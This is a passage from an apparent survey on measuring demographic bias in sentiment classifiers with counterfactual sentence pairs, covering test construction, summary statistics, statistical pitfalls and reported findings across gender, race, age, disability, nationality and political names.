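1. It finds the names in a text and groups all the expressions that refer to the same person.
2. It keeps the text only if exactly one such group refers to a person, and only if every expression in that group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built on a gendered noun such as "guy".
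3. It replaces those expressions with blanks. "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well" becomes "[Name] is excellent again, [she/he] plays [her/his] part well".
4. It fills the blanks consistently, using 30 common American male names and 30 female ones.

Both texts in a pair are made by filling in the template, so the test doesn't compare a famous actress with an unknown man. The program made 3,015 gender templates and 153,866 sentences or longer texts from the film reviews.

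Two native speakers rated samples of the edited sentences for fluency from 1 to 3. Gender edits averaged 2.61, but occupation edits averaged only 1.77 because many jobs are closely tied to their context. In one review, the "driver of the tour car" became the "secretary of the tour car". If the sentiment score changes after such an edit, the system may be reacting to a strange sentence rather than to the occupation.

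A language model can make more flexible edits. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave Google's LaMDA model real internet comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, the model replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man". These edits kept the comment coherent but changed the person's gender as well as their religion.

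Fryer and colleagues called a rewrite good if it read fluently, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label as the original and stayed reasonably close to it in meaning. On 200 comments about Islam, 62% of LaMDA's rewrites passed, compared with 84% for substitution from a word list and 33% for deleting the words. On comments about three other groups, LaMDA and substitution had about the same pass rate, between a third and a half.

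The choice of method also affected the measured difference. Fryer and colleagues tested a system that scores how toxic a comment is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among good pairs about Islam, the edited comment scored an average of 0.08 lower with substitution, 0.15 lower with LaMDA and 0.17 lower with deletion. Substitution replaced Islam with Christianity, while deletion left no religion, so the two methods test different changes. The methods also succeeded on different comments, which may account for some of the variation in these averages.

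Age and religion are harder to edit than gender. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that writers seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant to the topic, whereas "she" can become "he" almost anywhere. Human raters in that study judged fewer than half of the plain word swaps correct. The share rose above 70% when a language model chose the words and checked the results, but that method changed far fewer texts.

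*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the sentences from scratch. The user supplies only a type of bias and some groups. The model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences around them, rewrites each sentence for the other groups, and then varies the wording. Between 78% and 93% of the first batch of sentences were positive, so *BTC-SAM* adds a prompt for negative versions to balance the set.

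An automatic filter removed 1,279 test cases, or 17.6%, and two of the researchers then removed another 635 by hand. The errors show that a model can change more than the demographic variable. In one set, a group of friends ate barbecue, hot pot or tacos depending on their ethnicity. In another, a Christian "Sunday school teacher" became a Muslim "Friday school teacher", which is not a standard role in Islam.

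Generating the variants also adds some randomness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a language model write the variants for a hiring test three times, while keeping the tested model's responses fixed. Across nine attributes, the estimated effects had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points, and none changed sign. But this variation can be large relative to a small effect. The estimated advantage of listing better Spanish on an application was 2.6 points with one set of variants and 0.7 with another.

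### Turning pairs into a number

Suppose a system has scored N pairs, each with one member about group a and one about group b. Write dᵢ = R(aᵢ) − R(bᵢ) for the difference in pair i. The most common summary is the signed mean difference,

d̄ = (1/N) Σ dᵢ.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use this measure with a as the privileged group, so a positive value means that texts about the minority group get lower scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, the measure can range from −4 to 4. Averaging the labels treats a drop from 5 to 4 the same as a drop from 3 to 2, although the second changes the label from neutral to negative.

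The signed mean shows direction, but opposite differences cancel. Take ten pairs, five with a difference of +2 and five with −2. The mean is zero, the same as for a system that ignores the edit completely, even though the score moved by half the length of the scale in every pair. To detect this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also report the variance,

(1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

which is 4 in this example. Variance has the opposite weakness. If every pair had a difference of exactly +1, the variance would be zero.

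The mean absolute difference drops the signs before averaging:

(1/N) Σ |dᵢ|.

The mean absolute difference is 2 for the ten pairs, and it is zero only if the score never changes. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to predicted probabilities and describes it as a common measure. It can't be smaller than the size of the signed mean, and the two are equal only when no pair's score changes in the opposite direction to the mean. If a system favors women in some contexts and men in others, the two measures will be far apart.

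The flip rate is the share of cases in which the label changes. With one edited version per text, it is the share of pairs with dᵢ ≠ 0. For texts with several edited versions, Lohia defines it as the share of originals for which at least one version gets a different label. This rate can rise as the researcher adds versions. If each version had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the flip rate would be 5% with one version per text and 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, with seven.

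The same issue affects the failure rate that Kardkovács and colleagues use to compare test sets. They run every test case t in a set T on every model m in a set M, and compute

(1 / (|M| × |T|)) Σₘ Σₜ F(t, m),

where F is 1 if any two versions of the case get clearly different outputs and 0 otherwise. For race, their own sentences had a failure rate of 0.112, against 0.072 for the EEC. But their cases have four versions on average, which makes six possible comparisons, while the EEC cases in their count have two versions and so only one. Some of the higher rate may come from that alone. For numerical scores, someone also has to decide how large a difference counts. Kardkovács and colleagues use 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 but cite earlier work that used 0.05, so a difference of 0.1 is a failure under one rule and a pass under the other.

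A high flip rate doesn't imply a consistent direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign emergency patients to one of five urgency levels, then changed the patient's gender. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes were nearly balanced, with the woman rated less urgent 0.92 times as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 11.7% of pairs, but rated the woman less urgent 1.34 times as often as the man. Repeating an identical prompt changed the answer about 0.4% of the time. Such random variation raises the flip rate and the mean absolute difference but tends to average out in the signed mean.

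Two systems can also have the same signed mean and behave quite differently. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a mean of 0.12, which is 3% of the four-point range. It could come from a one-point drop in 12 of 100 pairs, or from a four-point drop, from very positive to very negative, in 3 of 100.

| Differences | Signed mean | Variance | Mean absolute difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
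| +2 in 5 of 10 pairs, −2 in the other 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| +1 in 12 of 100 pairs, 0 in the rest | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 12% |
| +4 in 3 of 100 pairs, 0 in the rest | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 3% |

Which of the last two is worse depends on how the scores are used. The small shifts may hardly matter to a company that acts only on very negative reviews, but the three large ones would each set off a false alarm. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade the region within 3% on their charts as a visual aid, but they call the cut-off arbitrary and warn that smaller differences may still be unacceptable.

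A table of one group's scores against the other's keeps the detail that these averages lose. Here is one for the system with three large drops, supposing that it gave each score to 20 of the 100 texts about group a:

| Score with group a | b scores 1 | b scores 2 | b scores 3 | b scores 4 | b scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
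| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

An invariant system would have all its pairs on the table's diagonal. Pairs below the diagonal score lower with group b, and pairs above it score lower with group a. All four measures can be calculated from the table. For example, if n(j, k) is the number of pairs that score j with group a and k with group b, the signed mean is (1/N) Σ (j − k) n(j, k). The table also shows where on the scale the changes happen, which the four measures do not.

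### Is the average difference larger than chance?

A mean difference of 0.01 over a thousand pairs might reflect a steady tendency or a few odd sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired t-test to tell these apart. It divides the mean difference by its standard error,

t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of comparisons. Pairing matters because a sentence with "ecstatic" and one with "miserable" have very different scores whoever they are about. Subtracting within each frame removes that variation.

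Suppose a system's 1,584 gender differences have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Then t is 0.01 / (0.05 / √1584), or about 8, which would be extremely unlikely if the true mean were zero. With the same mean and standard deviation but only 144 comparisons, as for race, t would be 2.4 and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true mean were zero) would be about 0.02.

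Both results would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 submissions for two kinds of bias, 438 tests in all, which is enough for about 22 false positives by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.05 / 438, or about 0.00011. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across all 438 tests at 5% or less, if each p-value is correct. In the example, the result with t = 8 easily meets the new threshold, but the one with t = 2.4 does not.

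A statistically significant difference can be very small. With 1,584 comparisons and a standard deviation of 0.05, a mean difference of 0.005 would pass the corrected threshold. A system can also show large differences and still pass as unbiased if differences in opposite directions cancel out. In the anger task, the systems with no significant gender difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, while the gaps in the systems that the test flagged averaged 0.02 or less.

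The test also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and in the EEC they are not. The pair "my wife" and "my husband" appears in all 144 frames. If a system has learned something odd about the word "wife", the test will count that one oddity as 144 separate pieces of evidence. The eleven comparisons within a frame also share their wording.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the damage. If comparisons come in clusters of m, and any two in a cluster have correlation ρ, then n comparisons are worth about as much as

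n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Treat each of the eleven person comparisons as a cluster of 144, and suppose that the correlation is a modest 0.1. The 1,584 comparisons are then worth about 104, and the t of 8 falls to about 2. That would not survive the correction. The real correlations will differ from system to system, and the steadier the effect of a particular word, the higher they will be. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help with this, because it takes the individual p-values as given.

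### What a fixed list of names can support

Results can also depend on which names are chosen, a problem psychologists have known about for decades. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark discussed in 1973 and took from earlier work by Edmund Coleman. Two experimenters compare how people perform on a language task with nouns and with verbs. Each picks random sets of nouns and verbs and tests many participants. One finds significantly higher results for nouns, and the other, using different words, finds significantly higher results for verbs.

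Both can be right about the words they used. Their tests show that new participants would probably give the same result with the same words, but not that new words would. Clark called the mistake of generalizing to new words from such tests the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". When items are treated as a fixed effect, the conclusion covers only the items tested. If the items are meant to stand for a larger group, the analysis should treat them as a random sample from it and allow for chance differences between samples. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests that allow for variation in only people or only words can produce at least ten times too many false positives in extreme cases.

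The race comparisons in the EEC are open to this problem. Every name appears in every frame, so differences between frames can't favor one race. But each name belongs to only one racial list, and a difference between the lists could come from a few unusual names. Suppose that a system has learned nothing about race, but that each name shifts the score by its own small amount, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Perhaps one name belongs to a popular singer and another to a film villain. The gap between two averages of 20 names will then have a standard deviation of

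0.02 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.006.

A gap of 0.006 is therefore not unusual. But it will appear in all 144 frames, because the names are the same each time. If the gap varies between frames with a standard deviation of 0.01, the paired t-test gives 0.006 / (0.01 / √144), or about 7, far above the corrected threshold. This result shows that these 20 names score differently from those 20, but not whether another 20 would. This matters because the race differences in the EEC study averaged only about 0.01 or less.

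One remedy is to make the name the unit of analysis. The researcher averages each name's score over all the frames and compares 20 averages with 20 others. In the example, the gap is then about one standard error, which is no evidence of anything. A more complete method is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation from frames and from names together:

R(i, j) = μ + β g(j) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j).

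Here R(i, j) is the score of frame i with name j, μ is a baseline, and g(j) is 0 or 1 depending on which list the name comes from. The random shifts due to the frame and the name are u(i) and v(j), and e(i, j) is the remaining variation. The group difference is β, and its margin of error now includes the variation between names. *DEPART* (2026) uses a model of this type to compare language models across benchmarks and languages. It notes that the approach is standard in psycholinguistics and that others recommend it for evaluating language models.

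Even this model can't make a chosen list of names a random sample. Kiritchenko and Mohammad took their names from an earlier study of bias, which had picked names with strong racial associations. At best the result extends to other names of that sort. Another researcher might choose quite different names, and that choice can affect the result. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication study of bias in word embeddings (the lists of numbers by which many systems represent words), found that the same measurement gave different results when it used different authors' word lists for the same category.

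The problem is much smaller for pronouns. English has few common alternatives to "he" and "she", so a researcher who wants to know how a system treats those two words can test them directly and doesn't need to generalize to others.

### Variation between training runs

So far the sentences and names have varied while the system stayed fixed. Training the system adds another source of random variation. Developers usually set some of a language model's weights at random before fine-tuning it, and then show it the training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines those initial weights and the order of the examples.

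*Your fairness may vary* (2021) measured the effect of the seed in systems that detect toxic text. Across seeds, one model's accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its score on equalized odds, which measures how far error rates differ between groups, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, it was among the best or the worst models in the study for combining accuracy with fairness. Fixing the seed may not remove the problem, since work reviewed in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* found substantial variation in group disparities even between runs with the same seed. According to *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), how researchers split their data into training and test sets can also have a notable effect.

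Averaging bias scores over several runs can make them more reliable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases (flawed reasoning habits) in language models rather than demographic biases. Some bias scores were near zero with one random seed and much higher with another, but the averages over three seeds gave a stable pattern.

Taking the majority vote of five trained copies, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did, also makes the result steadier. But the vote's bias isn't the average bias of the copies. Suppose there are two labels, and all five copies call a text about a man positive. Each copy has an independent 30% chance of calling the version about a woman negative. The vote changes only if at least three copies do so, which happens 16% of the time. If each copy had a 70% chance, the vote would change 84% of the time. The vote therefore understates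 weak tendencies and exaggerates strong ones, while a company that uses a single copy would see the label change 30% or 70% of the time. Reporting the five copies' results separately avoids this distortion.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can also miss variation that comes from pretraining, since most developers start from the same pretrained model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained from scratch with a different seed. The researchers fine-tuned each version five times to work out who a pronoun refers to, then measured gender bias in the resulting systems. The average bias score was 0.45, and the versions' own averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if pretraining made no difference. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the versions 25 more times each and found that their bias scores differed by 0.2. Someone who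 had trained one version by a standard method and the other by a supposedly fairer one could easily have attributed that difference to the method.

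## What have the tests found, and where in a system does the difference arise?

Most sentiment systems tested with counterfactual pairs give different scores when the demographic attribute of the person in the text changes, though the difference is usually small. Its size and direction depend on the attribute, the words that signal it and the system. In a few studies, researchers have also rebuilt systems with one component changed to find out which component causes the difference.

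### The 219 systems of 2018

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected 219 sets of scores from 50 teams across the five tasks of the 2018 competition. About three quarters of the sets differed significantly by gender, and 85% differed by race. The table shows how many systems gave higher scores to each group.

| Task | Women | Men | No significant gender difference | African American names | European American names | No significant race difference |
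|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

On valence, 31 of 36 systems gave different scores by gender and 33 by race. Of those 33, 29 scored sentences with European American names as more positive. The race results are fairly consistent across tasks, as most systems also rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful.

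The gender results are more mixed. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect them with two stereotypes, that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The first stereotype would also predict higher fear scores for women, but nearly twice as many systems gave higher fear scores to men as to women.

The 29 systems that favored European American names are not independent evidence. All the teams had the same training tweets, many drew on the same lexicons and pretrained models, and every system scored the same 40 names. An odd association in one widely used resource could have affected many of the results.

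The differences were small on average. In the systems with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the race gaps were smaller. The largest gap Kiritchenko and Mohammad report for a single pair is 0.34. They left the lowest-ranked system out of their charts for the emotion tasks because its differences covered the whole range from −1 to 1.

On all four emotion tasks, the systems that passed the gender test had larger average gaps between the man's and woman's sentences than the systems that failed. When the systems that passed scored the woman's sentence higher, the gap averaged 0.040 to 0.048, depending on the task. When they scored the man's higher, it averaged 0.042 to 0.049. In the systems that failed, the corresponding averages were between 0.008 and 0.025.

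The t-test is less likely to flag large differences when they run in opposite directions, because they cancel in the mean and increase its standard error. Suppose system A scores the woman higher by 0.04 in half of the 1,584 comparisons and lower by 0.04 in the other half. Its mean difference is zero, so it passes. System B scores her higher by 0.02 in 60% of comparisons and lower by 0.015 in the rest. Its mean difference is only 0.006, but it fails because the standard deviation is about 0.017, which makes t about 14. The edit still changes A's scores more than B's, by an average of 0.04 compared with 0.018.

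Most of the systems that passed also ranked poorly on the real tweets. Many of them seem to have shown no significant difference because their scores were erratic. The one extreme system may have contributed to this result, though Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't say which group it belonged to. In a group of twelve, a system with an average gap of 0.25 would add about 0.02 to the group's average. On valence, the five systems that passed had ordinary gaps of about 0.02.

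Kiritchenko and Mohammad also analyzed the four neutral templates alone. Only 5 of the 36 valence systems gave significantly different scores by gender, but this analysis had 44 comparisons per system instead of 1,584, so it was much less able to detect a difference. For most tasks, the average gaps were slightly larger than in the full set. A gendered word may have more influence on a score when no emotion word is present.

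### Age, disability and nationality

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and changed "old" to "young". They ran both versions through 15 existing tools, which labelled each sentence negative, neutral or positive. The tools were 66% more likely to label the "young" version positive, but the edit had no significant effect on negative labels.

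Strictly, the 66% describes only tools that use word lists and whose developers validated them on something other than social media. It comes from a regression that compares positive labels with neutral ones and has separate terms for different types of tool. For tools that learn from labelled text, the regression multiplies the ratio of 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no effect. When Díaz and colleagues analyzed the tools one at a time, only four of the 15 were significantly more likely to give "young" a positive label. Some of the edits also changed more than age. For example, "Old age is worth waiting for" makes little sense with "young" in place of "old".

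Tests for disability bias have found large effects in some tools and very small ones in others. Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, built 1,920 sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend". They filled the blank with clinical terms ("hearing loss"), everyday terms ("deaf"), terms for people without disabilities ("neurotypical") or common adjectives ("new"). The table shows how much each kind of term changed the average score, compared with sentences without one.

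| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | No disability | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that every tool they tested has a significant bias against disabled people. The evidence is weak for Google's service, because the common adjectives lowered its scores slightly more than the clinical terms did. A test with only clinical terms would have found nothing in TextBlob, which scores "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50 and the same sentence with "tall" in place of "blind" at 0. VADER's scores differed little with everyday terms. It works from a word list, and the clinical terms include "depression" and "attention deficit disorder", whose words are negative in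 many other contexts.

The same researchers also edited posts from Reddit and Twitter, replacing "disability" or "disabled" with the various terms. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, gave average scores of −0.44 to posts with clinical terms, −0.41 to those with everyday terms, and −0.12 to those with terms for people without disabilities.

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues had tested Google's service earlier, in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with each of 56 phrases, such as "a deaf person", and used published guidelines to class the phrases as recommended or non-recommended. On a scale from −1 to 1, the recommended phrases lowered the sentiment score by 0.04 on average and the others by 0.06.

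Individual phrases varied widely around these averages. "A person who is chronically ill" lowered the score by 0.09, while "an invalid" lowered it by 0.27. For Down's syndrome, the recommended phrase lowered the score by 0.14, more than an old slur, which lowered it by only 0.01. "A person without a disability" lowered it by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase. So some of the drop may have come from replacing a short pronoun with a longer and less usual phrase, or from the word "disability" itself.

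*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) used 8,891 English tweets. A program found the personal names and replaced each with a random common name of the same gender from a given country. Barriere and Cifuentes made 50 versions of every tweet for each country and scored them with a sentiment model downloaded over four million times a month.

Names from every country made the results more negative than they were for the original tweets. With US names, the number of tweets labelled negative rose by 5.0% and the number labelled positive fell by 4.9%. Barriere and Cifuentes think the substitution itself causes this general shift, because it can make tweets slightly unnatural. The comparison between countries is therefore more informative. The probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative" fell twice as far with Indian names as with US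 ones.

Which countries' names were at a disadvantage depended on the type of classifier. In an emotion classifier, Moroccan names increased the number of tweets labelled angry by 60%. But in a hate speech classifier, Moroccan names increased the number of tweets labelled hateful by only 2%, while British names increased it by 23.5%.

### Politicians' names

The largest of these name-swapping experiments is in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, which asked language models for the sentiment towards one named person in a sentence, rather than the sentiment of the whole sentence. The researchers inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 sentences from European news, of which 150 were positive, 150 neutral and 150 negative. They excluded sentences that would become false or absurd with another name, such as one about "IMF director Christine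 Lagarde". They also wrote male and female versions of each sentence.

The researchers gave the resulting 593,550 prompts to seven models in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and collected nearly 25 million labels. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 in two sizes and Qwen in two sizes. Each prompt included nine worked examples, and the researchers turned off random sampling.

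With so many names per sentence, subtracting one score from another is impractical. The study instead measures how mixed the labels for a sentence are, using entropy. If a share p₁ of the names gets "negative", p₂ gets "neutral" and p₃ gets "positive", the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃).

It is 0 if every name gets the same label, about 0.47 if nine tenths get one label and one tenth another, 1 if two labels split the names equally, and about 1.58 if all three do. The inconsistency of a model in a given language is the average over the m sentences:

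IC = (1/m) Σ H(Yᵢ),

where Yᵢ is the set of labels for sentence i. Like the flip rate, entropy has no direction. It also treats a split between positive and negative the same as a split between positive and neutral.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent to some degree. Average sentiment was generally more positive for politicians of the left, center-left and center than for those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. Adolf Hitler had an average of −0.81, Joseph Stalin −0.34, Donald Trump −0.23 and John F. Kennedy +0.13. These results do not settle whether a system should treat the names alike.

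Larger models were more accurate but showed stronger political differences. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (weights) rated the far right more negatively than the version with 8 billion did. In Arabic, only the larger version had a significant bias against the far right. Larger models also gave more similar labels across languages. The researchers suggest that a larger model can learn more of the implicit patterns in its training data.

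To separate politics from demographics, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician to match the politician's gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, which had averages between about −0.06 and +0.04, inconsistency fell, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the political differences largely disappeared. The models were therefore responding mostly to what they had learned about particular politicians.

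A small difference between demographic groups remained. Invented female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and Russian and non-Western names tended to score lower. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names began with "Vladimir", which a model may still associate with a real politician. The researchers did not check whether the invented names had political associations, so the remaining difference may not be purely demographic.

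### Newer models

Few published tests examine demographic bias in sentiment classification by the models of 2026. Rajiv and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on product reviews, but they looked for an overall lean and did not vary the people mentioned. Recent work on names mostly uses other tasks.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on decisions in ten areas, including hiring and finance. Changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, compared with 5.8% for changing the authority of a source and 5.0% for changing how the case was framed. In every area, the demographic rate was below the study's 5% allowance for noise. According to the study, this suggests that safeguards against demographic bias are working, but a small, consistent disadvantage for one group could still exist below that level.

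In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models that run on a user's own computer fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models showed consistent preferences for names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the strongest effect and race the weakest, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence. The models had to pick a name even if they associated both almost equally with the sentence. A sentiment classifier can give the sentence the same score with either name, so these results don't show how often its labels would change.

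### Which texts teach the association?

A sentiment system can acquire an association between a group and a feeling from its word list, its labelled examples or the much larger body of text used in pretraining. One way to find out which sources are responsible is to build a system that lacks some of them.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested a simple baseline of this kind, which learned a weight for each word from the competition's training tweets and used no other resource. Its scores still differed by gender, and its highest and lowest gender differences were 0.09 to 0.2 apart, depending on the task. Some gendered words must therefore have occurred more often in tweets with particular emotion scores.

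For race, the corresponding gap was under 0.002. On four of the five tasks, the baseline also leaned the opposite way from most of the competition systems, giving African American names slightly higher valence and European American names slightly higher anger, fear and sadness. This suggests but doesn't establish that the racial pattern in the other systems came from the lexicons and pretrained representations their developers had added. Those systems also used different learning methods, and nobody removed the added resources one at a time.

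Díaz and colleagues experimented with the training data. They used over a million tweets, which other researchers had labelled automatically by their emoticons, to train simple classifiers that count words and ignore their order. They trained one on all the tweets, another on only the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young", and a third on the rest. They then tested each classifier on 169 sentence pairs.

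| Training tweets | Average probability of "positive" with "young" | With "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| All except those | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

Removing the tweets with "old" or "young" from the training data nearly eliminated the difference, so these tweets were its source. The result is clear because nothing else changed, but the design nearly guaranteed it, since a classifier that only counts words can't learn a weight for a word that isn't in its training data. Removing the same tweets might reduce the difference much less in a system based on a pretrained model, which would already have been trained on millions of other texts containing "old" and "young".

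Evidence on pretraining text is less direct. Hutchinson and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "A person with cerebral palsy is ___" and scored its ten most likely completions with Google's sentiment service. For cerebral palsy, 34% of the completions were negative, compared with 18% for people without a disability, but for Down's syndrome only 9% were. They also found that "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were unusually common in online comments that mentioned mental illness. People had labelled 21% of these comments toxic, against 8% of all comments in the collection. Hutchinson and colleagues regard such text as a likely source of the bias, but they did not retrain a model without it.

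A name's familiarity to the model may also affect the score. Barriere and Cifuentes measured how unexpected each edited tweet was to the underlying language model (its perplexity). Among versions of the same tweet, those with more expected names tended to get more positive scores, and they propose that names common in pretraining text have an advantage. But the correlation between perplexity and the probability of "positive" was only about −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

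### With and without pretraining

The two multilingual studies from 2023 compared systems with different components on the same counterfactual pairs. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared pretrained systems with systems that had no pretraining, in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The baseline was a support vector machine, a classifier that learned from word counts in product reviews. The pretrained system was a version of BERT, pretrained in the language being tested and then trained on the same reviews.

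The baselines had the largest average differences in every language, for both gender and race. The pretrained systems were less biased overall, even though pretraining exposes a model to far more text and so might have been expected to add bias. Many systems gave men lower scores than women, and the minority group was not always the one disadvantaged. English systems tended to have smaller differences than systems in other languages.

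The baseline and pretrained systems also failed differently. When a sentence was about an immigrant group instead of an unmarked person, the German baseline often changed its label from very positive to very negative. The Japanese baseline often changed its label from neutral to very negative. The pretrained systems made many smaller changes, some of which favored the minority group and partly cancelled the rest.

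The design of the baseline helps explain the repeated flips. The baseline adds up a weight for each word, so replacing one word with another shifts the totals by the same amount in every sentence. If several template sentences are near the boundary between the same two labels, they will all flip in the same way. BERT takes the surrounding words into account, so the effect of the same edit can vary from sentence to sentence.

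The baseline and the pretrained system differ in more than pretraining. The baseline ignores word order, and it was much less accurate. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.38 in Japanese, compared with 0.62 for the pretrained system. The scores were 0.51 and 0.63 in German, and 0.53 and 0.65 in English. A weak classifier may react strongly to irrelevant words of all kinds. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers would have needed to train the BERT architecture on the reviews from a random starting point. Still, a developer who replaces this sort of baseline with a pretrained model should expect smaller average differences on these tests.

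### Many languages and English labels

Labelled reviews are scarce in most languages, so developers often take a model pretrained on many languages, train it on English reviews and apply it directly to another language. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. In their second study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether this imports bias. They built three versions of the system for each language:

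| Version | Pretraining text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | Target language |
| Multilingual | Many languages | Target language |
| Zero-shot | Many languages | English |

Developers would rarely build the middle version, but without it the two possible causes, the pretraining and the English reviews, would always change together. A difference between the monolingual and multilingual versions points to the pretraining, and a difference between the multilingual and zero-shot versions points to the English reviews.

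The zero-shot systems were usually more biased than the monolingual ones, sometimes much more. On average, no version favored the racial minority or immigrant group. The component that made the larger difference varied, and the table shows which it was in each case.

| Language | Gender | Race or immigration |
|---|---|---|
| English | Multilingual pretraining | Little change |
| German | Multilingual pretraining | Multilingual pretraining |
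| Spanish | Multilingual pretraining | English reviews |
| Japanese | Multilingual pretraining | Little change |
| Chinese | English reviews | Not tested |

The German results for immigrant groups changed most. Multilingual pretraining greatly increased the bias, because the system began to label many sentences about these groups very negative. Switching to English reviews then reduced the bias, so English labels don't always make it worse. The bias still stayed above the monolingual level, and some labels flipped from very positive to very negative. In Chinese, the monolingual and zero-shot systems had average gender differences of similar size but in opposite directions. The monolingual system's labels mostly moved by one step, while the zero-shot system's labels often flipped between the extremes.

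Spanish and German have gender agreement, in which other words change to match a noun's gender, while English, Japanese and Chinese have little or none. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues predicted that a multilingual model would blend these languages, bringing more gender information into those with little or no agreement and diluting it in Spanish and German. Consistent with this, multilingual models had more gender bias than monolingual ones in English, Japanese and Chinese, and less in Spanish and German.

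If each language had been equally likely to match the prediction or not, all five would have matched 1 time in 32. That is some support for the prediction, but five languages are few, and they differ in many ways besides gender agreement. The result also conflicts with the same study's statement that zero-shot systems have "equal or greater bias" than monolingual ones. That statement can't be true of gender bias in Spanish and German if cross-lingual transfer reduced it there. It fits the racial results better.

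The steps also changed more than one thing at a time. The multilingual model had 179 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the monolingual ones, and a vocabulary about four times as large. The researchers trained it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) 100 times higher. They trained the zero-shot version on over two million English reviews, and the others on 200,000 in their own language. The comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of multilingual pretraining from those of model size and training settings, or the effect of using English reviews from that of using more reviews.

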